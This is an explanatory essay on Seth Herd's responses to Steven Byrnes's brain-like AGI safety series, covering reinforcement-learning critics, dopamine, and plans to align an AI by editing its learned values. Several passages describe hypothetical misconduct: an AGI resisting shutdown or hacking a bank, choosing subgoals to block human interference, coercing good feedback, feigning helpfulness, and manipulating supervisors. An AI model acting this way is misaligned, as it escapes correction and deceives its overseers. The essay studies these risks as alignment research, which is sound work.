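# Seth Herd's responses to Steven Byrnes on brain-like AGI safety

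## Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI, and how Herd came to it

Steven Byrnes and Seth Herd both work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems with goals people would want them to have. Byrnes is a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit research institute. His main work is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that he published in 2022 and last revised in June 2026. In it, he asks how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the brain's principles of learning and choosing. An AGI is an AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Herd, a former computational neuroscientist, accepts most of Byrnes's picture of the brain. Since 2023 he has adapted it to his own view of human motivation and to agents built from language models, which Byrnes mostly leaves aside.

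### Reinforcement learning

Both men describe the brain in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. The score is the reward, and the reward function is the fixed rule that produces it, for instance one point for winning a game and nothing otherwise. The part of the system that picks actions is the actor. Because rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, many systems also have a critic, a learned component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. In the standard notation the critic estimates

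V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after, and γ a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic improves by checking each estimate against the next one. Its error at each step is

δ = r + γV(new) − V(old)

that is, the reward that just came in, plus the discounted new estimate, minus the old estimate.

In his essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Herd illustrates this with a standard laboratory experiment in which a red light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. If each second is one step, the pellet has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, a fully trained critic values the situation at 0.81 when the light comes on, 0.9 a second later, and 1 just before the food arrives. When the pellet arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the critic fully predicted it.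 The light, which the mouse could not predict, produces an error of about 0.73. In recordings from animals, dopamine release shifts from the food to the light in the same way, which is why neuroscientists treat dopamine as roughly this error signal.

The last ingredient is a world model, which is learned knowledge of what leads to what. A system with a world model can consider an action before taking it, predict the result, and have the critic score the prediction. This combination of learning from reward and planning with a model is called model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes uses the term loosely enough to cover a child who has burned a finger on a stove and later thinks of touching it as bad and plans around it. He concedes that the brain would not meet many textbook definitions. Textbooks usually let reward depend only on the state of the world and the action, but he argues that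 in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region learns from scratch. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, he groups the regions that do into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of brain volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but its billions or trillions of adjustable parameters start out random, so its outputs are useless to the animal early in life.

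The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares it to the part of a company's software that encodes specific business rules, such as which form to attach to a tax return from Texas. In the brain, these include rules like "when cold, get goosebumps" and the list of muscles to contract when vomiting. The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals, above all reward, to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses this to explain why similar learning machinery makes a squirrel good at burying nuts and a human good at gaining status, though he warns that the example is oversimplified. The principle is familiar from AI, where one learning algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward and the data.

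Connecting the two is difficult. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent birds, debt or soy sauce. For birds, mice have a second, hardwired detector in the brainstem that responds to expanding dark shapes overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. No hardwired circuit could detect debt in this way, but people still find the thought of it unpleasant, so something must carry information from learned concepts to innate circuits.

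Byrnes gives that job to "thought assessors", perhaps hundreds or thousands of small predictors within the Learning Subsystem. Each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for salivation or for goosebumps, based on whatever is active in the cortex. Their outputs form a scorecard for the current thought. Fixed circuits can use the scorecard because it always has the same entries, whatever the thought is about. The most important entry for long-term plans is a guess at the thought's valence, Byrnes's word for the positive or negative value that the brain assigns to a thought.

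For example, a person who skipped breakfast might be working at a desk at noon. Circuits in the hypothalamus detect the shortage of energy and, by a hardwired rule, produce a sensation of hunger, begin rewarding the cortex for getting food, and turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Meanwhile, the thought in the cortex changes from "finish this page" to "go down and buy soup". Byrnes thinks the cortex can't hold both thoughts at once, because each is a pattern across much of the cortex and they would need the same neurons.

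The soup thought activates learned concepts, and the assessors respond to them. One predicts a salty taste, another predicts salivation, and the valence assessor supplies a guess based on earlier soups. The Steering Subsystem combines this scorecard with its own information about hunger and produces the actual valence. It may pass the assessor's guess through unchanged, override it, or do something in between. Here the valence is strongly positive, so the thought persists and starts to control the legs. If the valence had been lower than that of the thought of the unfinished page, the soup thought would have faded and the thought of the page would have returned.

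With the first spoonful, taste signals go to both the cortex and the medulla, a part of the brainstem. Hardwired circuits in the medulla react to the actual soup. If it is better than the assessors predicted, correction signals adjust them, and tomorrow's thought of soup will score higher. Nausea would have changed the outcome earlier, because when the stomach is upset, the Steering Subsystem responds to a prediction of eating by lowering the valence. Byrnes uses this to explain why ordering a cake for next week feels unpleasant while ill today.

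In reinforcement learning terms, the cortex is roughly the actor and world model together, the valence assessor is the critic, and the Steering Subsystem contains the reward function. The match is imperfect because the Steering Subsystem often passes on the critic's estimate, so the signal that trains and controls the cortex is part reward and part prediction of reward.

Byrnes concludes from this scheme that all human motives come ultimately from the Steering Subsystem. Someone on hunger strike for freedom may experience the hunger as an intrusion and the love of freedom as their true self. Byrnes traces both to innate drives, with the love of freedom arising through social instincts and a great deal of learning. He compares this with MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever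 and would not develop a desire for justice.

Byrnes presents this account as his own belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists, which he thinks never exists. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals, calls his work a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Some researchers dispute his claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains innate specialised modules, and others liken evolution to pretraining that leaves it with useful behaviour at birth. If they are right, the two subsystems are less sharply divided than Byrnes says, and the genome may have more ways to reach learned concepts than his scheme allows.

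### What "brain-like" means

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future AI that works for the same underlying reasons as human intelligence, using similar learning algorithms, whether its designers copied those algorithms from the brain or reinvented them. His rough practical test is whether a system does model-based reinforcement learning with an actor and a critic.

In *What's the problem*, the first post, Byrnes excludes whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of an actual brain into a computer, from brain-like AGI. He also doesn't require spiking neurons or any other low-level resemblance to the brain, a design process like evolution, or consciousness. He expects engineers to leave out whatever parts of the brain they can. People born without a cerebellum can hold down jobs and live independently, and others are highly intelligent without ever having had a sense of smell, so an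 AGI could presumably do without either.

Byrnes's case for alarm rests on the claim that human drives are optional too. He expects any AGI to need a few innate drives to start learning, probably curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and language, but he thinks it could lack sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness. His evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who make elaborate plans and understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it, but are not motivated by it. This evidence does not fully support his claim. Byrnes himself grants that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. Their example shows that intelligence is possible with unusual social drives, but leaves open whether it could develop with none.

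Byrnes thinks there is a well over 50 percent chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to matter. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says he expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI rather than from scaling up language models. In January 2026, he guessed that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he said the date could fall outside that range.

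### The reward function that nobody can write

Evolution set the human reward function. In a brain-like AGI, a programmer would have to write it and could put in anything. Byrnes expects programmers to make the obvious choices. If a machine learning researcher is asked for an AI that increases a bank balance, the reward function will contain the bank balance. This would work well until the system became capable enough to find methods its makers never intended, such as borrowing the money or breaking into the bank's website. The system would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it could not raise the balance while off.

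A better rule would be to increase the reward whenever the AI does what its supervisor wants. Byrnes lists this as a possibility but says no one knows how to implement it. Part of the difficulty is that the AI's concept of its supervisor's wishes would be one of millions or billions of unlabelled entries in its learned world model, and the reward function is code written before any of those entries existed. In the brain, the thought assessors bridge this gap. Another option would be to copy the circuits behind human kindness, but neuroscientists have not yet worked out what those circuits do. Developers don't need to wait for that research, because an AGI can be useful without kindness. For these reasons, Byrnes expects AGI to have inhuman and dangerous motives by default.

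Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur who also divides the brain in two, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a cortex alone has no more goals than a map does, and he aims to reproduce only the cortex. Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone has no goals, but replies that nobody means to stop there. He argues that a useful AGI will have some steering system attached, and that its safety depends on how people design that system, which Hawkins barely discusses. This reply seems right, but it shows only that the design of the reward function matters a great deal. To argue that every easy design ends in catastrophe, Byrnes relies on the further argument about unintended methods.

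Byrnes therefore regards brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety without liking earthquakes.

### Herd's route from brain models to alignment

Herd came to the same subject through neuroscience. From 1999 to 2022 he worked with Randy O'Reilly and members of his computational cognitive neuroscience laboratory, building neural network models of several brain systems. They based the models on experiments with people and recordings from single cells in animals. Herd was particularly interested in how those systems combine to produce complex decisions and beliefs. His papers from these years include a 2020 paper on a model of the dopamine system, with Jessica Mollick as first author, and *Neural mechanisms of human decision-making* (2021).

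Herd's work overlapped with Byrnes's before Herd wrote about him. Byrnes counts O'Reilly among the scientists who believe that the cortex learns from scratch, and he cites Herd's 2021 paper for the idea that people compare options one after another, as in the lunch example. Both men are also unusually reticent for scientists. Byrnes hopes that people will work out the fine details of the cortex's algorithm last, because knowing them would help more with building AGI than with making it safe. Herd has held back his theory of how the brain forms goals, partly for the same reason.

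Herd takes up Byrnes directly in three essays:

- March 2023: *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that human values are largely the estimates of a learned critic. Herd calls the view consistent with Byrnes's theories and equates his critic with Byrnes's thought assessor.
- September 2023: an essay on steering subsystems distinguishes several ways in which brains and AI systems pursue goals. In it Herd endorses the proposal in Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023) to edit an AI's values directly. Byrnes commented on a draft.
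- January 2024: Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, groups that plan with two others, one of them for language model agents, as alternatives to aligning an AI through reward.

Much of his other writing is about language models. It includes *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (April 2023) and *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (September 2025), which both link to the March 2023 essay on the critic.

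## What steers a mind: Herd and Byrnes on the learned critic

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd argues from laboratory animals to the design of safe AI in four steps:

1. In animals, dopamine behaves like the signal of a reinforcement learning critic.
2. The human brain applies the same computation to everything people decide about, including abstract ideas such as freedom.
3. What people call their values are therefore, roughly, estimates of future reward.
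4. An AI that worked like a brain would also take its direction mainly from its critic, so the critic is the place to align it.

Only the first step rests on direct measurement, and Herd labels the second an extrapolation.

### Dopamine in the laboratory

For a move from situation s to situation s′, the critic's error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and after each step the critic shifts V(s) by a small fraction of δ.

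Suppose that food follows a light only half the time, that the food is worth 1, and that γ is also 1, so delay costs nothing. A trained critic values the light at 0.5. Before the light the animal expects nothing, because it can't tell when the light will come. The errors are then:

- when the light comes on, 0 + 0.5 − 0 = +0.5
- if food arrives, 1 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.5
- if no food arrives, 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

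Over many trials, the errors from trials with food and trials without it cancel out, so the estimate stays at 0.5. If food came three times in four, the light would produce an error of +0.75, the food +0.25, and the absence of food −0.75.

Dopamine in animals roughly follows this arithmetic. Herd reports that a light followed by food half the time triggers half as much dopamine as a light always followed by food, and that the food then triggers roughly half the full amount of dopamine.

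The match has exceptions. Some dopamine neurons fire in response to a punishment, when the formula predicts a pause. Herd suggests that this may direct attention to whatever caused the punishment. The dopamine response also scales with recent experience. Four pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never received more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently received ten. Herd concludes that people do not maximise any single quantity, because how much they value something depends on what they have had before. This complicates his third step, because if values are estimates of future reward, the unit of the estimate keeps changing.

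### From food pellets to freedom

The best recordings come from animals, and from rewards a few seconds away. Doctors put electrodes into human brains only when treatment requires it, and the animal recordings don't cover thoughts about subjects like politics. So Herd's evidence for extending the theory to people is indirect. Brain scans show changes in blood oxygen that match dopamine release when people receive money or social rewards. In monkeys, dopamine neurons respond when the animal is about to get information about a coming drink of water, even though the information doesn't change the odds or the amount. The monkey result is stronger evidence than the scans because information is more abstract than water. But the water is still only moments away, and Herd calls none of these results directly demonstrative.

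One reason to doubt the extension is that a textbook critic learns slowly over long delays, because value passes back from the reward only one time step per attempt. Byrnes notes in his series that if the brain's time step is 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million vacations to learn to plan one a month ahead. His answer is that a concept can stay active for many time steps. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so one lunch may be enough to connect the thought with the food. Herd needs a similar mechanism for his critic to value anything as remote as freedom. Byrnes's answer explains how the brain could do what Herd proposes, but doesn't establish that it does.

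Herd also argues that the hypothesis explains a lot. Someone writing software adopts dozens of small aims, such as breaking the problem into pieces or writing a function for one piece. If the critic gives each of these a value in its context, subgoals and lifelong values lie on one continuum. A good critic also reduces the need for planning, since a player who can judge a board position needn't look ahead to the end of the game. Herd finds the same theory in a 2006 popular book by the neuroscientist Read Montague, who says the human superpower is the ability to treat almost anything as a reward. Explaining a lot is weaker support than a neural recording, because a theory on which any concept can acquire any value will fit nearly any behaviour.

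Herd said he would stop believing that the system treats abstract matters like concrete ones if he was wrong about one finding. As he remembers it, rodents exploring a new cage show dopamine spikes about once a second, with no physical or social reward present. He had not tracked down the paper or checked its methods when he wrote this.

The last step is about engineering. The critic's output is simple compared with the rest of the system, amounting to how strongly the system will pursue what it is now thinking about. Herd expects people to find this easier to read and edit than the mass of concepts and habits around it. They would still have to decide what they wanted the AI to value, find the matching concepts inside it, and guard against its values shifting later. In the comments, Herd adds that the scheme might work in an AI even if the human brain works differently. That seems right,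 since an engineer could build a system governed by its critic whether or not evolution did, and it makes the proposal less dependent on neuroscience than the four steps suggest.

### Three kinds of steering

A critic can govern behaviour in more than one way. In his September 2023 essay, Herd uses "steering subsystem" to mean the parts of a mind most directly responsible for pursuing goals, and he describes three ways these parts work in people.

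**A critic may only train habits.** It scores what the actor has just done and the actor changes accordingly, but the system doesn't look ahead. Herd's example is opening the fridge when he walks past it, even when he isn't hungry. With enough practice such habits become more flexible, and he stops opening the fridge when he is full because feeling full has come to predict no reward. He hesitates to call this steering because the critic only extends the effect of reward on training. For example, if a system gets reward for finding diamonds, the critic also rewards it for reaching places that lead to diamonds.

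**The critic scores predicted outcomes.** A chess player imagines a move, pictures the position a few moves later, and judges it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, also combines a search through possible moves with a learned estimate of how good the resulting positions are. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2019), an early version of the paper published in 2021, describes how brain regions might do this. Some areas of cortex quickly propose a plan, and other areas, together with the medial temporal lobe, can then predict its likely outcomes. The model also includes an actor and a critic, which scores those outcomes. Such a system will change its behaviour when it learns that its actions have different effects than before, while a habit may not change. Herd thinks people probably search only a few steps deep. He bases this partly on introspection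 and notes that researchers have not thoroughly tested longer and more complex decisions.

**An explicit goal can drive planning.** A person who decides to buy a snack or start a business can work backward from that goal to the steps that would achieve it, and each step can become a goal of its own. Language model agents work this way when their developers prompt them to create a plan for a stated goal and then carry out each step separately.

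The essay also revises Herd's vocabulary. In March he wrote that the system would pursue a concept as a goal if the critic gave it a high value. By September he distinguished values, which are the critic's estimates of future reward, from goals, which are the specific aims a person adopts. This distinction matters for safety. Developers can write an explicit goal in plain language, which gives them a second thing to align besides the critic. But a system that divides its tasks into subgoals may arrive at bad ones, such as Herd's example of preventing human interference. He had already called it "terrifyingly dangerous" to let a system choose its subgoals, because no clear line separates them from final goals.

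### Are the differences from Byrnes only terminological?

In a footnote to *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd notes that Byrnes counts the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, as part of the thought assessors, while the usual actor-critic account counts them as part of the actor. Herd calls such differences "purely terminological", because the proposed function is at least approximately the same in both accounts.

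Herd is mostly right about function. Both accounts include a learned predictor that estimates how well a plan will turn out, and both hold that people compare options one after another. The error formula suits such comparisons. If the thought of going to the gym has a value of 0.4 and the next thought, of going to a café, has a value of 0.7, the change is +0.3 in the café's favour. Herd gives this as one reason why the brain would signal changes in value instead of totals. But Byrnes supposes that the brain briefly switches off learning from these changes when an unrelated thought interrupts. For example, someone doing maths homework might consider taking the square root of both sides, and a fifth of a second later an alarm might remind them of an appointment. The value of the appointment has no bearing on whether the square root was a good idea.

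Herd and Byrnes make different factual claims about anatomy. Herd places the critic in the amygdala and related areas below the cortex, and describes the striatum as heavily involved in selecting actions. Byrnes places the thought assessors in what he calls the extended striatum, which includes part of the amygdala, and the valence assessor in the striatum itself. His actor is roughly the cortex. They disagree less than this suggests, because Byrnes also accepts that loops between cortex and striatum help to select among competing actions. The disagreement would matter to an experimenter who wanted to record a person's values, but not to someone editing an artificial critic, because its designers would know where they had put it.

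A larger difference, in how the two use the word "steering", arose after Herd wrote that footnote. Byrnes reserves it for innate circuits, so in *Two subsystems* neither the striatum nor the amygdala counts as steering. Herd applies it to whatever directs behaviour, and most of that is learned.

| Part of the mind | Byrnes | Herd |
|---|---|---|
| Innate circuits that supply reward | Steering Subsystem | The source of the critic's first reward signals |
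| Learned estimate of value | Thought assessor, in the Learning Subsystem | Critic; a steering subsystem when it helps choose actions |
| Explicit goal | A thought in the cortex, which lasts if its valence is high | A steering subsystem that drives planning |

This affects what an engineer would have to edit. On Herd's account, changing the critic changes what steers the system. In Byrnes's model, the critic supplies a guess, which the Steering Subsystem may overrule. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats had learned to dread a cue for an intensely salty taste. When they ran short of salt, the cue attracted them at once. On his reading, the learned guess was still negative, but innate circuits overrode it because they received a prediction of salt when the rats needed it. An AI with a similar override could act against an edited critic.

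The reward function would also keep training the critic after the edit. Suppose engineers set the value of some outcome to 1, but the reward function gives no reward for it. Each time the outcome occurs, the error is negative. If the critic corrects a tenth of its error each time, the value falls to about 0.35 after ten occurrences and below 0.1 after twenty-two. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this effect, in which continued learning makes an AGI's motives match future reward more closely. Byrnes warns that the match can become too close, so that an AGI whose reward includes human feedback might force people to give it good feedback.

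So besides editing the critic, engineers who accept Byrnes's model have to design the reward function or limit later learning. Their views overlap, since Byrnes proposed the editing plan that Herd endorses, and Herd lists shifting values among the problems his scheme leaves unsolved. But Herd's vocabulary makes the critic look more final than it is in Byrnes's model.

### Would such a critic reward daydreaming?

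If the thought of freedom releases dopamine, a person could get that reward signal by sitting still and thinking of freedom. AI researchers call this wireheading, obtaining the reward signal without achieving what it stands for. Herd raises the problem himself and suggests that the critic learns to tell imagining from planning. Rodents can learn that a red light predicts food except when a blue light comes on with it. Similarly, some sign in the brain that a thought is mere imagination could cancel the prediction of reward.

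One commenter replied that this treated two problems as one: how a critic could learn abstract values, and how it could distinguish reality from imagination. They said the blue light solved neither, and doubted that a critic open to any idea could work at all. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, they preferred a fixed foundation of social motives, although they admitted that such motives can also reinforce themselves, as in cults. They thought these episodes end when they conflict with survival.

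Herd agreed about survival and made it central to his answer. Someone who spends the afternoon dreaming of fresh meat is very hungry by evening, and the critic learns that something went wrong. Someone who loses a job after months of arguing about freedom online may come to value both the arguing and the concept of freedom less. Imagined experiences are also weaker than real ones, so real rewards and punishments override them in the end.

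The error formula supports part of this. With γ at 1, a daydream that raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5 produces an error of +0.5. When the daydream ends with no meal, the estimate falls back to 0 and the error is −0.5, which lowers the daydream's value next time. But the formula describes learning, and doesn't explain what stops a pleasant thought while it is happening. This is harder to explain in Byrnes's model, because positive valence keeps a thought going.

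Byrnes can appeal to an innate override, which Herd does not use. His example comes from the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy afraid of heights stood on top of a twelve-foot ladder until, after about fifteen minutes, the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes thinks a brainstem circuit shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and the learned predictors of fear then corrected themselves. His model of digestion has a similar rule, in which the brainstem stops enzyme production if no food comes for a long time. Such a rule for valence would cut short a fruitless daydream without the person having to learn from hunger that it was fruitless.

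Herd thinks people probably have an innate reward for social approval, but he looked for hard evidence that approval is rewarding from birth and found none. People might instead learn to value it because it tends to come with food, water and shelter. Herd considers whether approval is innately rewarding unimportant for judging how far the critic's associations can reach. It matters a good deal for Byrnes's argument, because he expects an AGI to lack human social drives unless someone builds them in. If ordinary learning can produce such drives from simpler rewards, some of them might appear without being programmed. But an AI that valued approval only as a sign of other rewards could stop valuing it once it had a better way to get them.

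### The heroin objection

Another commenter challenged the idea that the critic holds a person's values. They wrote that heroin would excite their reward system, yet they do not prefer it. Anyone who extracted that circuitry and studied it alone, they argued, would conclude that they valued heroin. They believed their aversion was in the actor and came from everything they had learned so far.

Separating reward from value resolves part of this disagreement. The pleasure of heroin is part of r, the reward someone gets if they take it. The critic's estimate V applies to the plan of taking it, and can be very low in a person who has never tried the drug. Herd makes roughly this point when he says he avoids heroin because he gives a huge negative value to a life of stealing and scrounging for the next dose. He grants that habits can run without the critic, but says that the critic trained them,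 so it still controls behaviour apart from errors in how the training generalises. When people think ahead, he says, the critic controls behaviour directly.

He then concedes that the critic can score only the consequences that come to mind, and that the actor probably governs which ones do. This weakens the case for editing the critic alone. Suppose the pleasure of heroin scores +10 and the withdrawal and degradation −50. A person who thinks of both gets −40 and refuses, while someone with the same critic who thinks only of the pleasure gets +10 and accepts. An AI with well-chosen values could go wrong in the same way if its habits of thought kept it from considering the relevant consequences.

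The commenter also argued that a critic starts out ignorant and has to lead the actor through a kind of curriculum, giving small rewards for promising steps that people did not evolve to value for their own sake. Herd agreed. In his view, the critic comes to represent adult values only after the critic, the actor and the world model have learned a great deal from one another. He therefore thought the key question was whether people could reprogram the critic once the rest of the system knew enough.

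## Choosing an AI's goals from what it has already learned

Byrnes's 2023 plan for "mediocre alignment" would reprogram the critic in this way. Developers would let an AI learn about the world, find a suitable concept among those it had learned, and edit the critic so that the AI wanted that concept above all else. Byrnes described the plan as roughly what he would propose if someone published a dangerously capable brain-like algorithm tomorrow.

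### Making a moon-lover

Byrnes introduces the plan with a human example. A teenager hears the coolest person they know say that the moon is awesome, and becomes a moon fan. Thoughts involving the moon now feel good, so the teenager puts up moon posters, collects moon trading cards and likes the idea of going there. Byrnes explains this with a simplified model in which a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its parts.

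Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thought of collecting moon cards is 60 percent "moon" and 40 percent "collecting cards". At first the moon has a valence of 0 and collecting cards a valence of 1, so the thought scores

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

Once the moon's valence rises to 10, the same thought scores

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

If going out for pizza scores 3, the teenager would have chosen it before the change but now chooses the cards. Changing one number has raised the score of every thought that includes the moon.

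A simple average would also make the thought of a supervillain blowing up the moon appealing. Byrnes suggests that people imagine this in two steps, first with the moon present and then with it absent, and that the brain responds to the change. With the numbers above, the change is 0 − 10 = −10, so the thought is very unpleasant. He loosely relates this to the critic's error signal and says he is unsure of the details.

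Collecting the cards does nothing for the moon, which shows a weakness of the model. If valence depends on how closely a thought matches a concept, an AI might prefer plans that resemble its goal over plans that achieve it.

### The same edit in an AI

For an AI, Byrnes uses "human flourishing" as his example of a concept. The plan then runs as follows:

1. Train the AI as if capability were the only aim, until it has the concept. An AI that has taken in a lot of human language will need it to understand what people mean by the phrase.
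2. Pause, and look for the matching activity inside the AI, for example by showing it videos and recording which artificial neurons respond when someone says "human flourishing".
3. Check the candidate by studying when else those neurons are active and what they connect to.
4. Edit the critic so that the concept has an extremely high valence, and perhaps set everything else to zero.
5. Resume, but restrict later learning so that this desire can't fade and no other can rival it. The AI goes on learning facts about the world.

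Setting everything else to zero could make the AI incompetent. If recharging its battery has no value, it may not do it. In principle, it could think "I'll recharge so that I can help people flourish" and find the thought appealing because of its second half. Byrnes doubts that a real AI could work everything out this way, so he suggests letting the old values decay gradually while ordinary learning gives useful steps new values. He expects a step to end up with less value than the goal it serves, but he admits that the AI might reflect on its life and choose the steps over the goal.

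He is more confident that the AI would not deliberately deceive itself, for instance by deciding that hydrogen counts as human flourishing. It would judge a plan to deceive itself by its current values, just as someone who loves the moon would not try to protect it by taping a paper circle to the ceiling and coming to believe that the circle is the moon. One commenter replied that people do something similar all the time. They value "peace and harmony", take this to mean avoiding conflict, and resist correction because they are already succeeding by their own standards. Byrnes agreed that an AI built to his plan could fail in this way. His argument rules out a plan to adopt a false belief, but an AI could start with a poor idea of its goal.

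### Herd's wider category

In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), Herd groups Byrnes's plan with two others that use an AI's own knowledge to define its goals. In one, for language model agents, developers state the goal in ordinary language and build the agent so that its prompts to itself lead to actions that serve the goal, with reviews along the way. The other is "retarget the search", which the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed in 2022 for networks that develop goal-directed search on their own during training. Researchers would find the part of the network that represents the search's goal, find the network's concept of what they want, and make that concept the search's new goal. Herd considers this the most technically difficult of the three plans, and he doubts that AGI will arise from such a network.

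In his January 2024 essay, Herd calls this family of approaches "goals selected from learned knowledge". To show how it differs from rewarding good behaviour, he imagines teaching an alien what kindness means. A teacher could show the alien many examples of people helping each other, but it might conclude that the word meant something closer to charity. If the teacher could read the alien's mind, they could say "that!" whenever it thought of kindness. Rewarding behaviour is like teaching by example in that it has to create the right goal, whereas selecting a goal only requires that the AI already have the concept.

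Herd also expects the concepts to be better, because a system that learns by prediction can compare its whole prediction with everything that happened, while a reward gives it only a single number to learn from. He distinguishes goal selection from raising children, because a parent can tell a child that hitting people is bad but can't control how much the child cares, whereas an engineer could set the strength of an AI's aversion directly.

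Herd goes too far when he says this removes the worry about inner alignment, the risk that training gives an AI different goals from the ones its trainers rewarded. Byrnes's plan starts with an AI that reinforcement learning has already shaped, and its earlier goals disappear only if the edit fully overrides them, which Herd notes in a footnote might not happen. The category's boundary is also less clear than the alien example suggests. A commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots to give answers people like, may also work by selecting behaviour the model has already learned. Herd agreed and said "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name.

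### How low is the tax?

The alignment tax is the extra effort and resources needed to build an AI safely. Herd argues that it is low for Byrnes's plan and for the language-agent plan because both suit kinds of AI that developers are likely to build anyway, and neither adds much design work or computation. If he is right, developers might adopt these plans voluntarily, without agreements between competitors that may be impossible to reach. He also worries that a promising plan gives people an excuse to develop AI as fast as they can.

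The edit itself seems to take little effort, but the work around it may take much more. Byrnes says the AI might need training in a robot body to learn that the world is real and videos are not, which could put a careful developer at a disadvantage. In *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* (2026), he warns against relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. A brain-like AGI would have millions of concepts and would keep changing, so its developers might have to pause it repeatedly while a less careful firm let its AGI run. Herd's case is therefore strongest if one edit is enough.

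Herd likes another of Byrnes's ideas, which is to train extra outputs that show developers what the AI is thinking about, but he thinks its alignment tax is fairly high. Byrnes imagines 30,000 of these outputs, one for every word in the dictionary. He says that even ten million might conceivably add only 1 percent to the AI's computation, but that figure is a guess and leaves out the work of labelling examples to train them on.

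### "Promising" and "least bad"

Herd calls Byrnes's plan promising, by which he means that he hasn't found a compelling argument that it would fail. Byrnes calls it the least bad plan he knows, but his view is similar, since he has no strong reason to think it would work or to think it wouldn't. Herd still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent, even if the plans are as good as he thinks, because developers might be careless or choose a bad goal, the AI's goals might shift, or several AIs might come into conflict.

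Herd and Byrnes differ more in how they respond. Herd wants people to scrutinise the plan because developers will probably try something like it. Byrnes also expects anyone building a brain-like AGI to think of it, but with so much at stake, he wants a strong reason to expect a plan to work. He spends most of his time on an alternative, a reward function modelled on human social instincts, which he hopes would make an AI kind in roughly the way people become kind.

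His account of compassion shows what such a reward function might need. He thinks innate circuits that respond to faces and voices train a second, learned detector of other people. This detector learns only when someone is physically present, but it still responds to thoughts about people at other times. The thought of a friend suffering abroad is therefore unpleasant, and people don't learn to stop caring about a friend who is away. An AI rewarded only for its visible behaviour would have no such reaction, and would learn that harming people lowers its reward only if someone catches it.

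A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) objected that people behave well largely because they depend on one another and expect to be caught if they don't. Byrnes agreed, and said he usually cites human kindness only to show that such motives are possible. In the 2026 revision of his series, he added designing reward functions to his list of recommended research and rated it four stars out of five. Herd's approach is meant to make this task unnecessary.

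### Human flourishing or following instructions

Herd would rather select a different goal, "do what I mean, and check with me". He thinks it is simpler than human flourishing, so the AI is more likely to have learned it adequately and developers are more likely to find it. It would also let developers correct their mistakes. In January 2024, he wrote that he would not trust language models to understand human flourishing in every context, but he thought they understood an instruction to let a team shut them down for adjustments.

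Byrnes's main objection is what he calls the first-person problem. Videos can show an AI what flourishing looks like, but being sincerely helpful is a fact about the AI's own motives. To find the matching activity, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way. Herd's version of the procedure is to tell the AI to think about doing whatever it is told, check that it is thinking of that, and then strengthen the connections from the concept to the critic. Developers would not have to wait for a sincere act, but they would still have to read the AI's thoughts to do the check. Byrnes has since written a series of essays partly to solve the first-person problem, and he now has a vague idea of a solution but little hope that it would work.

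His second objection applies even if developers find the concept. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that helpful and obedient AIs need a principled distinction between advising people and manipulating them, which is very hard to define because people's goals are unsettled and open to influence. This is a serious problem for Herd's proposal because an AI that checks with its supervisor has to describe the options, and how it describes them can change what the supervisor wants. Byrnes also asks what such an AI should do if its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead. He is unsure whether a wish to be helpful would correct its own errors in such cases, but leans towards thinking it would not.

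Even so, an AI that wrongly believes it is helping may let people stop it, while one devoted to its own idea of flourishing has a reason to refuse. This difference supports Herd's choice for a first attempt.

### Finding the right concept in time

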